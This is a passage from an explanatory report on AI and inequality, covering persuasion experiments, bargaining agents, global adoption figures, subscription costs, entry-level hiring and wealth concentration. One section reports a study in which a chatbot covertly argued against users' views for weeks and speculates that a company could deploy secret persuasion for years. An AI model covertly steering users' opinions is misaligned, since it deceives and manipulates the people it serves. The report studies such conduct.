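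A campaign may also gain from having a better model than its rival. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, and Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive.

### When nobody asked to be persuaded

All of these participants had agreed to take part in a conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to what a chatbot company could do in secret. They built a chatbot and got 3,160 people to use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used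 the ordinary version and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero. A broader three-question measure showed a small effect. A single open conversation moved support by 21 points.

One reason is that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. A passing remark is also weaker than a sustained argument. The comparison favors the open conversation a little, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, while some of the covert remarks were weeks old. But even among people who had a chat with an opening within the previous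 day, the covert effect was less than a third as large as the effect of the open conversation.

Users of the covert version were somewhat more likely to call it biased and less willing to keep using it, so a company that tried this might lose customers. Velez and colleagues chose a subject on which people should be fairly easy to persuade, which makes the small effect more reassuring. However, their instructions to the chatbot were restrained, and a determined company could train a model specifically to persuade and use it that way for years.

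### What money can buy

To change a vote, a message has to reach someone and then convince them. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) includes both steps in comparing the cost of AI with that of ordinary campaigning. AI makes it much cheaper to convince people, but they still have to be willing to listen.

Suppose a campaign contacts a million voters and 1% of them agree to a 14-minute text conversation. Human canvassers would need about 2,300 hours for the 10,000 conversations, while an AI could hold them all in an afternoon. If support rose by 21 points, as in the open conversations about basic income, the campaign would gain 2,100 supporters. If the effect faded as it did in the British experiments, about 300 would remain some months later. The campaign would probably gain fewer in a real election, where people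 have firmer views.

On these numbers, a rich campaign's main advantage is now that it can buy more attention, rather than hire more persuaders, and can buy it again just before the vote, when earlier effects have faded. Organisations that already have a large audience also have an advantage, and some AI companies have both an audience and money to spend on campaigns. But the covert experiment suggests that owning a popular chatbot isn't an easy way to change opinions in secret.

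So far there is little sign of AI persuasion working at scale. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if campaigns and intelligence agencies had superhuman persuaders, we should see results, and we don't. This argument is reasonable against very large effects but weaker against small ones. A 1-point shift could decide a close election, and it would be very hard to trace to a chatbot.

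### Would cheap agents for everyone cancel the advantage?

One counterargument is that consumers and citizens will have agents too, which is partly right for bargaining. In Project Deal, the disadvantage came from having a worse agent than other people, and in the all-Opus markets nobody had a worse agent. Even a weak agent may be better than none. In the simulations by Zhu and colleagues, the weaker buyers still got discounts of 3% to 5%, while a shopper who never haggles gets no discount. Shops could offset these discounts, however, by raising their list prices.

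Cheap agents may also soon be good enough to avoid very bad deals. In the experiments by Liang and Xu, the weakest tier of models accepted contracts that lost money in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier. A mid-tier agent could therefore protect its user from such contracts while still losing a few percent to a better agent.

Sellers can also deceive agents. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) reports that nine models bought an obviously fake bargain in 37% of 6,156 simulated shopping trips, though Claude Opus never did. Retailers also disagree about whether to admit shoppers' agents, and Amazon blocks outside ones, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026).

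A cheap agent may take more of its user's time. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 11,200 negotiations and found that agents got 13.7% more on average when a user answered their questions and approved the deal. A user who only sent messages such as "I'll leave it to you" added nothing. The benefit was 19% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 1.7% for the more capable Claude Sonnet 5, too little to rule out chance. People who can't afford a good agent might make up for it with effort, as long as they have the time. An AI simulated the users, though, so this needs testing with real people.

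These bargaining experiments mainly varied the quality of agents, not their availability or quantity. A person with one agent may still be at a disadvantage against someone with a thousand equally good ones, like the investor in the flat-hunting example.

In politics, cheap AI could help small charities and grassroots campaigns compete with richer rivals, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out. Citizens' own AI could also correct false claims. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that AI could strengthen people's belief in a conspiracy theory about as readily as weaken it, but that a later correction reversed the increase. But the correction has to reach the people who were misled, and those who don't suspect anything are unlikely to ask for one.

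Equal access would also leave the suppliers of AI with a good deal of power. Loupia (2026) reports in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* that Anthropic has been asking law firms how an agent should defend its client without crushing the other side. A company that supplies agents to both buyer and seller has to decide this for both. Hackenburg and colleagues note that suppliers could tilt a political contest by choosing which positions their models will argue for, even if every campaign had the same model.

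## Who has access to AI and who uses it

Nearly a fifth of the world's working-age people used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) in the second quarter of 2026. That count includes people who asked a free chatbot a single question. At the other extreme, staff at a company that builds frontier models may each have several AI agents working for them all day. Access can mean having any AI, having plenty of good AI or having the best AI, and a country or a person can catch up in one while falling behind in another.

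### Any AI at all

Microsoft publishes one of the broadest estimates of AI use, the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) explains that researchers start from anonymised usage data the company collects, then adjust for how many people in each country are online and which devices and operating systems they have. The results are probably less certain where most people go online only by phone, because Microsoft has less data on phone-only users.

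The first-quarter figures below come directly from Microsoft. The second-quarter figures come from two news reports on Microsoft's September release: IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) and a Thai-language report by the news agency InfoQuest (2026). "Global North" and "Global South" roughly mean richer and poorer countries.

| | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
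| World | 17.8% | 18.8% |
| Global North | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| United Arab Emirates | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| South Korea | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| Japan | 22.5% | 24.7% |
| Thailand | 12.4% | 13.4% |

(IT之家 gives 70.1% for the Emirates in both quarters, probably by carrying over the older number.)

The United States is home to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) ranks it only 21st by the share of working-age people who use AI, far behind Norway (48.6%), Ireland (48.4%) and France (47.8%). People in the Global South are less likely to use AI than people in the Global North, but there are so many more of them that they make up roughly two-thirds of AI users. This estimate follows from the averages for the North, the South and the world, which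 are consistent only if about four-fifths of working-age people live in the South.

### Is the gap between countries closing?

Whether the gap in AI use between the Global North and South is widening depends on the measure. In one quarter, the North's lead grew from 12.1 to 12.6 percentage points, and Microsoft describes the gap as widening. But the rate of use grew by about 5% in both regions, so the North's rate stayed at about 1.8 times the South's. If the South keeps adding 0.8 percentage points a quarter, it will reach the North's current rate in about four years.

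The gap in AI use between richer and poorer countries, measured in percentage points, would probably widen early on even if everyone eventually got AI. Suppose the share of people using AI in one country rises from 10% to 30%, 60%, 80% and then 85%, and a second country follows one step behind. The gap is 20 points when the first country reaches 30%, 30 points when it reaches 60%, then 20 and finally 5. Only 18.8% of the world uses AI, so nobody can tell from the widening gap whether poorer countries will catch up or stay behind.

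AI use may level off at a lower rate in poorer countries than in richer ones. According to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, nearly four billion people lack the electricity, internet connection or computing needed to use AI. The gap between countries widens sharply where national income per head is below $20,000, and in parts of sub-Saharan Africa and Asia fewer than 10% of people use AI. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* also identifies weak skills, management and institutions as obstacles. AI companies can't remove most of these obstacles by cutting their prices.

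Language is an obstacle that AI companies can do more about. In countries such as Malawi and Laos, most people speak languages with little digital text to train a model on. Microsoft found that fewer people use AI there than in countries with similar incomes and internet access. In early 2026, AI became better at Asian languages, and South Korea, Thailand and Japan had some of the fastest growth in AI use. Microsoft thinks the improvement was part of the reason.

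AI has spread faster than the internet did. It reached 1.2 billion users in under three years, by Microsoft's count. In the United States, a third of working-age people were using it about three and a half years after ChatGPT came out, whereas about a quarter of households had internet access in 1998, five years after the first popular web browser. These figures compare people with households, but the difference in speed is large. AI had an advantage, though, because most people could try a chatbot just by opening a web page. Getting online in 1998 meant buying a computer and paying for a connection, and mobile phones didn't work until masts were built. AI has therefore spread quickly among people who already had the older technologies, but it can't spread much faster than those technologies do among everyone else.

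### How much people use it

Microsoft counts a one-time user the same as a daily user. Anthropic's Economic Index instead measures the amount of use, based on large samples of conversations with Claude that software classifies automatically. For the March 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) divided each place's use by its working-age population and found that use had become more unequal between countries but less unequal between American states. The 20 countries with the highest use per person accounted for 48% of the total in February 2026, up from 45% in an earlier edition. The share of the top five states fell from 30% to 24% in six months. Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), a summary of the same findings, reports that the Gini coefficient rose from 0.46 to 0.50 between countries and fell from 0.37 to 0.29 between states.

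These calculations give every country equal weight, so Luxembourg counts as much as India. India is the second-largest user of Claude, with 5.8% of all use in November 2025, according to Anthropic's brief on the country. But nearly a fifth of the world's working-age people live there, so use per person is about a third of the world average. A fairly small group accounts for much of the country's use.

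American states are converging in their use of AI, while countries are not. One likely reason is that people in Mississippi and California pay the same price for Claude in the same currency, mostly speak the same language and nearly all have electricity. Between countries, national income per head explains much of the difference in use, according to the January edition of the index by Anthropic (2026). It is uncertain how long the states will take to reach roughly equal use per person. The January estimate was two to five years, and the March estimate was five to nine.

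Some of the convergence between states may also be an artefact of how Anthropic counts usage. Programmers have been moving from the Claude website to Claude Code, a coding agent whose traffic Anthropic counts separately. The index's geographic comparisons started with conversations on the website. If California's programmers have switched to Claude Code, the state's AI use will appear to fall even if it has grown.

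AI use differs greatly by occupation. Tasks that belong to computing and mathematical jobs made up 35% of conversations on the Claude website in February 2026, but those jobs are about 4% of American employment. Tasks that belong to cooks, drivers and builders barely appear. However, Anthropic doesn't know what its users do for a living. It infers an occupation from the task, so a student's programming homework looks like a software developer's work.

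Use seems to be spreading beyond early enthusiasts. Between November and February, the share of conversations that were personal rose from 35% to 42%, and the average American wage for the kind of task people brought to Claude fell from $49.30 an hour to $47.90. Lower-paid people may be joining, but the same changes would appear if well-paid people who already used Claude had started asking about everyday things such as football scores. Programmers leaving the website also lowered the average wage.

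Latecomers may have a disadvantage even after they join. People who had been using Claude for at least six months had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. When Anthropic compared people who were doing the same narrow task, the difference was about 3 points, and with further adjustments for country, language model and purpose it was about 4. If practice is the cause, places that adopt AI early will get better at it while others are still waiting. But people who found Claude useless had already left, and early adopters may have been unusually skilled to begin with. (Claude also judged for itself which conversations were successful.)

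### What more and better AI costs

Microsoft's statistics count people who use only the free version of a chatbot as AI users, but people generally have to pay for the most capable models, or to use them for hours. Lund and Teel (2026), in *AI Literacy*, point out that good lawyers, doctors and financial advisers have always served those who could afford them, and argue that paid versions of AI add to this inequality.

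Around December 2025 OpenAI charged $20 a month for ChatGPT Plus and $200 a month for ChatGPT Pro. *Artificial Intelligence for the few*, an online essay, tests whether people can afford them with a standard that a UN commission uses for broadband: a service should cost no more than 2% of national income per head. The income needed is the yearly price divided by 0.02:

$$\frac{\$240}{0.02} = \$12{,}000 \qquad \frac{\$2{,}400}{0.02} = \$120{,}000$$

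The essay applies a standard for affordable basic internet access to AI subscriptions, and finds that no country meets it for Pro and only "a handful" meet it for Plus. The count for Plus is too low. More than 80 countries and territories have an income per head above roughly $14,000, the World Bank's threshold for high income, and that is enough to meet the standard. It also seems odd to apply a standard for basic internet access to a company's most expensive subscription. Within the United States, the essay finds that the top fifth of earners can afford Pro by this standard, while the bottom tenth can't afford even Plus.

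The difference between a rich country and a poor one is far bigger. The table uses approximate average incomes per head of $80,000 in the United States and $1,000 in Uganda. The $1 hourly cost of running an agent is an assumption, and actual costs vary enormously with the model and the task.

| | Cost per year | Share of average income, United States | Share of average income, Uganda |
|---|---|---|---|
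| Free chatbot | $0 | 0% | 0% |
| ChatGPT Plus | $240 | 0.3% | 24% |
| ChatGPT Pro | $2,400 | 3% | 240% |
| One agent running day and night | $8,760 | 11% | 876% |

Plus is a minor expense for a typical American, and Pro is a large but affordable one. A typical Ugandan would have to spend nearly a quarter of their income on Plus, and their entire income wouldn't cover Pro.

Low wages also make agents less attractive to employers. Over a 2,000-hour working year, an American earning $80,000 makes $40 an hour and a Ugandan earning $1,000 makes 50 cents. An agent that costs $1 an hour is far cheaper than the American, but it is worth using instead of the Ugandan only if it gets at least twice as much done in an hour. It might do so for paperwork or programming, but not for physical work such as carrying water. Poor countries may therefore adopt agents later partly because they have less reason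 to, which would spare some jobs there but also hold back productivity.

It is harder to say how much someone loses by having a weaker model. In February 2026, people with paid Claude accounts could choose any of Anthropic's main models, and they used Opus, the most capable class, about half the time. They picked it more often for coding (55%) than for educational tasks (45%). Across all use of the website, Opus's share rose by 1.5 percentage points for every extra $10 an hour that a task would pay in the labour market. This pattern suggests that a mid-range model is good enough for a lot of everyday work, although some people were probably saving Opus for more important tasks because of usage limits, and others just stuck with the default.

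Agentic work demands more of a model than chat does. The June edition of the index reports that Opus handled 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of ordinary conversations and sessions with Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work (Anthropic, 2026). The median conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds in those products, compared with a single instruction in Claude Code. As people move from chatting to delegating, they may care more about having the best model, since they no longer correct it at each step.

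Better-paid work also uses more AI. Anthropic measured this in tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. A typical conversation about the best-paid third of tasks used 2.07 times as many tokens as one about the worst-paid third. The better-paid tasks involved 1.53 times as many exchanges, and Claude wrote 1.34 times as much in each. In one exception, conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens as those about statistical assistants' tasks, though pharmacists earn nearly three times as much.

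### The very best AI, and who owns the machines

A twofold difference in tokens is small compared with how heavily some organisations now use agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, the AI agents that staff worked with directly put in six hours for every hour an employee worked. At the assumed price of $1 an hour, that much agent time would cost 15% of the wage of a worker who earns $40 an hour, and 12 times the wage of one who earns 50 cents. Anthropic staff wrote more code per person, processed more contracts and closed more sales, and the same employees produced more after they took up new AI tools than before.

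They also ran into a limit, because even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. So staff now spend time building tools to keep track of the agents. The need to check agents' work should reduce the advantage of having huge numbers of them, at least until companies trust them enough to stop checking. It won't remove that advantage, because a rich organisation can hire more people to check.

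AI laboratories have each new model before anyone else because they train and test it. They can then sell it to everybody, offer it only to selected organisations or keep it to themselves, and governments sometimes intervene in that decision. There can be good reasons for a selective release. If a model is very good at finding security flaws in software, it seems sensible to let the people who maintain the software use it before criminals can, although a private company then decides who gets protected first.

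How much a laboratory's head start matters depends on what the model can do. If the laboratory has a model that writes slightly better essays two months before its customers get it, hardly anyone suffers. But if the model can make money on financial markets or speed up work on its own successor, the laboratory's lead may have grown by the time the model goes on sale. Usage statistics would not show this, because they measure how many people have AI and not how far ahead the leaders are.

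To stay in this position, a company needs a great deal of compute, meaning the chips and data centres used to train and run AI. Sharp and colleagues argue that only a few large technology firms can afford to train a frontier model. Running a finished model costs far less, so many more companies can build products on top of one. They also describe how a firm's lead could grow, because having more customers gives it more data, which it can use to build better agents and attract still more customers.

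*Artificial Intelligence for the few* cites work by Vili Lehdonvirta and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute that divides countries into a "Compute North" and a "Compute South". A few rich countries have the chips needed to develop advanced AI, and the rest have to rent access to them. The essay argues that this lets the owners set prices and rules. Renting becomes a handicap when chips are scarce or governments are in dispute, because the owner can then supply someone else. At other times, several suppliers may compete for a country's business. A country may also host data centres it doesn't control. For example, a data centre in Ireland may belong to an American company, which gives Ireland some power to tax and regulate it but no say in which models it runs.

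### What spreads access

Several factors could make access to AI more equal. AI companies want as many users as possible, so Sharp and colleagues expect basic agents to be cheap and widespread. They also point out that models are getting cheaper to run, and that for many tasks extra capability brings less and less benefit. If both trends continue, nearly everyone could have a good-enough agent, even while the richest have better ones.

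Two percent of a $1,000 annual income is $20, so a typical Ugandan could afford the level of capability ChatGPT Plus offered in late 2025 once its price fell from $240 a year to roughly $20. That would take a little under four years if the price halved every year, or about 13 months if it fell tenfold every year. In the meantime, people with more money would move on to something better, which would still give them an edge in contests like the flat hunt.

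Open-weight models also widen access, because their makers publish the trained parameters and anyone with suitable hardware can run them. The best ones usually trail the frontier by months. Most people will never own the hardware, but they can still benefit, because any hosting company can offer the same model and has to compete on price. The maker also can't take a published model back. But Sharp and colleagues argue that open models replace the barrier of price with barriers of hardware and expertise, so well-resourced organisations may benefit most. A constant lag can also become more serious if progress speeds up. If AI improves twice as much in six months as it used to, a six-month-old model is twice as far behind.

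The World Bank recommends that poorer countries adapt cheap "small AI" to local needs and languages rather than build frontier models. A farmer may get more from a simple program that identifies crop diseases in her own language than from a much more advanced one in English. This approach could raise incomes substantially, but countries that follow it would still depend on others for the most capable systems.

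Lund and Teel acknowledge that people of modest means can now get legal, medical and financial information that used to require an expensive professional. But they think AI will widen the gap because it multiplies abilities that people already have. They argue that an expert uses it to do far more research, while someone with little schooling uses it to get answers. They give no data for this, and the Argentine experiment, in which AI helped less educated people more, suggests the opposite.

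### What usage data miss

The biggest gap in usage data is that they don't measure benefit. Someone might spend an hour with Claude saving a business or writing fan fiction. Heavy use can even mean that someone keeps asking because the answers aren't working. So if use grows faster in rich countries, it doesn't follow that their incomes will too, though Anthropic warned in September 2025 that this might happen and that poorer countries might stop catching up.

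The data also reveal more about conversations than about the people having them. A company can see what someone asked and roughly where they live, but generally has to guess at their income, education and job. Researchers can ask about these directly in surveys, but they have trouble reaching a representative sample. Anthropic linked the survey answers of about 9,700 people to their use of Claude. About 30% of them worked in computing or mathematics and 23% in management, compared with 4% and 7% of American workers. The sample excluded people who rarely used Claude.

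It is even harder to tell who uses AI through company accounts. When a bank builds a model into its own software, the AI company sees one customer sending millions of requests. It may not know whether those requests help ten analysts or answer questions from a million account holders. In February 2026, sales outreach to businesses and financial market monitoring were among the tasks whose share of this traffic had at least doubled. This kind of use matters a great deal for inequality because the firm's owners may get most of the gain, and the people affected may never open a chatbot or know that AI was involved.

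Outsiders can't easily check how people use AI, because a few laboratories hold most of the data. Anthropic acknowledges in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that what laboratories publish often addresses their own questions rather than those of independent researchers, and that public datasets contain too much casual use. Earlier in 2026, the company let three outside groups design studies of Claude conversations and analyze the data, which Anthropic's staff collected.

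## What has happened to pay, profits and fortunes

Payrolls, national accounts and share prices give some idea of who gains from AI, which usage data can't show. In the United States, which has unusually detailed figures, employers are hiring fewer young people for work that AI can do. Workers also get the smallest share of income on record, and the richest 1% own the largest share of wealth on record. AI probably explains part of the hiring slowdown and a good deal of the recent rise in share prices. AI is harder to blame for workers' low share of income, which has been falling since about 2000.

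### Fewer first jobs

The best-known evidence on hiring comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used ADP's records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work a language model could plausibly do, and split them into five groups. Software development is among the most exposed occupations and manual labour among the least.

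ChatGPT came out in November 2022. By June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and risen by about 10% in the other three. The shortfall, compared with a world in which exposed jobs had kept pace, is

$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 0.19$$

or 19%, up from 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no such shortfall. In the same exposed occupations, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10%. There was no sign of mass job loss either, since employment across all ages grew by 4% in the most exposed group and 6% overall.

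Firms mostly did this by hiring fewer young people, and they did not lay off more of them. The experiments in which AI helped novices most could not have detected the drop in hiring, because they covered only people who already had the job.

Base pay hardly changed, but it leaves out bonuses and company shares, which are largest in well-paid jobs exposed to AI. Pay statistics also cover only people who have been hired. If a firm that used to hire 100 graduates at $50,000 now hires 81 at the same salary, average pay is unchanged but graduates as a group earn 19% less there. Most of the young people who missed out on exposed jobs seem to have found other work, as total employment in their age group fell by only about 2%, while employment in every older group grew.

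The effect of AI on employment seems to depend on how it is used. Using Anthropic's data on conversations with Claude, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment fell in occupations where automation was common, but not where augmentation was common, and there workers over 40 did slightly better. One possible reason is that AI is good at what people learn from textbooks and worse at what they pick up on the job, so it can do work that graduates would otherwise do, while helping their managers.

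### Is AI the reason?

The study describes a pattern but doesn't show its cause. A rival explanation is that employers stopped hiring because interest rates rose sharply in 2022. In EIG's *Looking for the Ladder*, the economists Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet call the AI diagnosis flawed. According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*, they found that job advertisements in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

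Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) argue in a reply, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, that interest rates affect employment overall but don't explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more. They test this in their August update by adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. The relative fall for young people in the most exposed group was 17.8 percentage points with the adjustment and 17.9 without it. The gap also kept widening after rates stabilised and started to fall. However, the sensitivity measure uses pre-2020 data and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss some of what happened in offices.

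Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation makes more difference, halving the fall to about 9 points. Something other than AI may have hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic. But graduate jobs may also be in trouble because AI can do graduate work, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The pandemic also complicates the timing. Exposed occupations boomed in 2020, and 13 of the roughly 30 points they have lost since their peak only reversed that boom.

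The most serious doubt is whether ADP's customers, which tend to be large firms, resemble the rest of the country. In ADP's data, young people's employment grew 13.2 percentage points less in the most exposed group than in the least exposed one from 2022 to 2024. In a Census Bureau survey, the gap was only 2.2 points, which could be due to chance. The two sources match closely for professional, information and financial services, and differ most for education, health and government. Young people trying to start an office career therefore probably face a problem, but the 19% figure shouldn't be applied to the whole economy.

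Other research mostly finds small effects. *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (Atkinson and Yamco, Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, 2026) also finds a link only for younger workers, and infers a slight effect on total unemployment. *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* (Leigh, 2026) cites studies from Denmark and Australia that found little evidence that AI is to blame for weak entry-level hiring. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?* concludes that AI has probably had little effect on overall employment but may be partly why new graduates are struggling.

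Brookings calls claims of harm to particular groups premature and warns against relying on companies' explanations for layoffs, since chief executives who hired too many people during the pandemic would rather attribute the cuts to AI. It also notes that early data are a weak guide to what comes next, because AI is improving fast and firms take years to reorganise around a new technology. The same caution applies to studies that found no effect.

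### Workers' share of income

American workers received 52.7% of what businesses outside farming produced in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). This is the lowest labour share since the series began in 1947. The Commerce Department's broader measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of the whole economy's income, was 49.6%. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 may become the only year since 1929 in which less than half of national income went to workers.

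As in the ten-person economy at the start, pay can rise while the labour share falls. Leaving aside differences between price indexes,

$$\text{labour share} = \frac{\text{hourly pay} \times \text{hours}}{\text{value of output}} = \frac{\text{real hourly pay}}{\text{output per hour}}$$

so the share falls whenever pay grows more slowly than productivity. In the year to the third quarter, real hourly pay rose by 0.7% and output per hour by 2.4%. The formula then gives a fall of about 1.7%, close to the 1.6% in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026). Workers gained a little, but most of the extra output went to somebody else.

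The timing of the fall in the labour share makes it hard to blame on AI. The share was 63.9% in early 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*, and has fallen by 11.2 percentage points since. Only about 0.9 points of that came in the latest year. This is roughly twice the average yearly fall, which would fit the idea that AI is speeding up an older trend, but a single year is too short to tell, and the share also moves with the business cycle.

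Profits can also rise without AI. Fortune (2026) reports an analysis by Morgan Stanley's Michael Gapen, who found that profits of non-financial companies rose by $400.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and that their margins were close to the highest since the Second World War. Gapen attributed this to companies' power to raise prices rather than to better productivity.

The AI boom may have contributed indirectly to a lower labour share. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, four Federal Reserve economists, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), found that demand from data centres had pushed up the price of memory chips and other inputs enough to raise overall inflation. Sellers of those inputs earn more, while everyone else's wages buy less. This could lower the labour share even if AI replaced no workers.

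### Where the AI money goes

So far, much more money has gone into building AI than into replacing people with it. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest American technology companies made $380 billion of capital investments in 2025 and were expected to spend about twice that in 2026. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the AI buildout will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, according to Brookings' *The $10 trillion question*. As a share of the economy, that would be larger than the railway boom.

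AI laboratories rent much of their computing from cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, which fill their data centres with chips and other equipment. Most of this equipment comes from abroad, so some of the early winners are foreign manufacturers and their shareholders. The economist Jason Furman, a former chairman of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, assumes that three-quarters of the extra spending on data centres goes on imports. He therefore estimates in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) that the buildout has raised American GDP by only about 0.3%.

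The laboratories' revenue has grown extremely fast, but that doesn't mean they are profitable. A laboratory has to pay for research and training before it can sell a model, and it may need to start paying for the next one straight away. The cloud companies are taking a similar risk on a larger scale. *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), an article for a Chinese financial news outlet, says that Google's parent company Alphabet and the carmaker Tesla both reported strong revenue growth on 23 July 2026, but both had spent more cash than they took in.

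Wachter and Wachter argue that the big spenders risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in proportion. A rough calculation shows how much they need. Two years of investment at the rates above comes to about $1.14 trillion. If the equipment lasts five years and investors want a return of 10% a year, it has to bring in

$$\$1.14\text{ trillion} \times \frac{0.10}{1 - 1.10^{-5}} \approx \$300\text{ billion a year}$$

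which is about 0.9% of American GDP. (Not all of the investment is for AI, and buildings last longer than chips, so the true figure is probably lower.) If the whole sum came out of American wages, it would lower the labour share by nearly a percentage point. But it could also come from new products, from customers abroad or from rival companies. If it doesn't come at all, the shareholders lose.

Carollo and colleagues name OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX's xAI as the leading American laboratories. Anyone with a brokerage account can invest in the last three through their parent companies, although SpaceX went public only in June 2026. The public can also invest indirectly in the other two, because Microsoft has a stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have stakes in Anthropic. Most of the gains still go to people who were already rich, because the richest tenth of Americans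 own nearly 90% of shares, according to 虎嗅网's *AI加剧美国财富不平等* (2026). Founders, employees and early investors also receive the gains made before a company goes public.

### Fortunes on paper

The richest 1% of Americans held 32% of the country's wealth in late 2025, the highest share since records began in 1989, according to Federal Reserve data cited in the same article. The bottom half held 2.5%. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, said in a July speech that the top 0.1% held 15% (Barr (2026), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*).

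Changes in share prices alone can move these figures a long way. Suppose a country has wealth of 100, with 30 in shares and 70 in other assets. The richest tenth own 27 of the shares and 33 of the other assets, so they hold 60% of all wealth. If share prices rise by half, they hold 73.5 out of 115, or 64%. Nobody's wages have changed, and the rest of the population is slightly richer too. If share prices then fall by a third, the richest tenth again hold 60%.

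AI accounts for a large part of the recent stock market boom, though not all of it. Furman finds that seven companies involved in the AI buildout more than tripled in value after ChatGPT came out, while the rest of the American market rose by about half. The seven supplied two-fifths of the total gain, which implies that their share of the market grew from roughly a seventh to a quarter. If they had grown only as fast as the rest, the total gain would have been about 30% smaller, which is one crude estimate of AI's contribution. It would be too high if these companies would have outgrown the others without AI, and too low if hopes for AI also lifted the rest of the market.

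Elon Musk became the world's first trillionaire in June 2026, around the time SpaceX listed its shares, according to Raw Story's *Economist warns Musk's trillionaire fortune is a 'grave threat' to democracy worldwide* (2026). A trillion dollars is about 3% of what the United States produces in a year. The article quotes the economist Gabriel Zucman, who calculates that the richest 0.00001%, at most about 35 Americans, could buy 14% of a year's output.

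Nobody can say precisely how much of Musk's trillion dollars is due to AI, though it contributed to the share prices of both SpaceX and Tesla. SpaceX owns xAI, but it also launches rockets and sells satellite internet, and Tesla sells cars. A share price reflects the whole company, including investors' hopes for things it hasn't built yet.

Fortunes of this kind can shrink quickly. On the day of the Alphabet and Tesla reports, seven large technology companies together lost about $800 billion in value. Furman estimates that if the whole boom reversed, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second, which is not a recession. Measured wealth inequality would probably fall, but that wouldn't help builders who lost work because data centres were cancelled.

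While paper wealth lasts, its owners can borrow against it, use it to buy other companies or spend it on politics. It also affects people nearby. CNN's *AI is powering an economy in which many Americans are falling behind* (2026) describes a San Francisco food pantry with more than 200 people on its waiting list, a couple of miles from AI companies whose high salaries have helped push up rents.

### Has AI already widened inequality?

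In *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, the economist Paul Krugman (2026) argues that AI is worsening long-standing inequality. Data centres use vast amounts of capital but employ very few people, he reasons, so demand for workers falls when investors fund them instead of houses or factories. He expects slower wage growth and perhaps falling real wages, but not mass unemployment. More income would then go to owners of capital, particularly a small class of extremely wealthy people.

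Furman provides some support for the first step. Private investment outside data centres, computers and communications equipment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Spending on building factories fell by 22% in a year, and on offices by 13%. But AI may not have caused these falls. Demand for offices, for example, was already weak after the pandemic.

The two economists seem to disagree about the effect on jobs. In Furman's simulation, the buildout and the stock boom together lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points, because construction and spending by shareholders who had grown richer added more demand than higher interest rates took away. Both could be right, since Furman is estimating total demand during the boom, while Krugman is concerned with what workers can earn in an economy that invests in data centres instead of factories. Furman acknowledges on a companion page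 that the model tends to show small responses to any change (Furman, in *What If?*).

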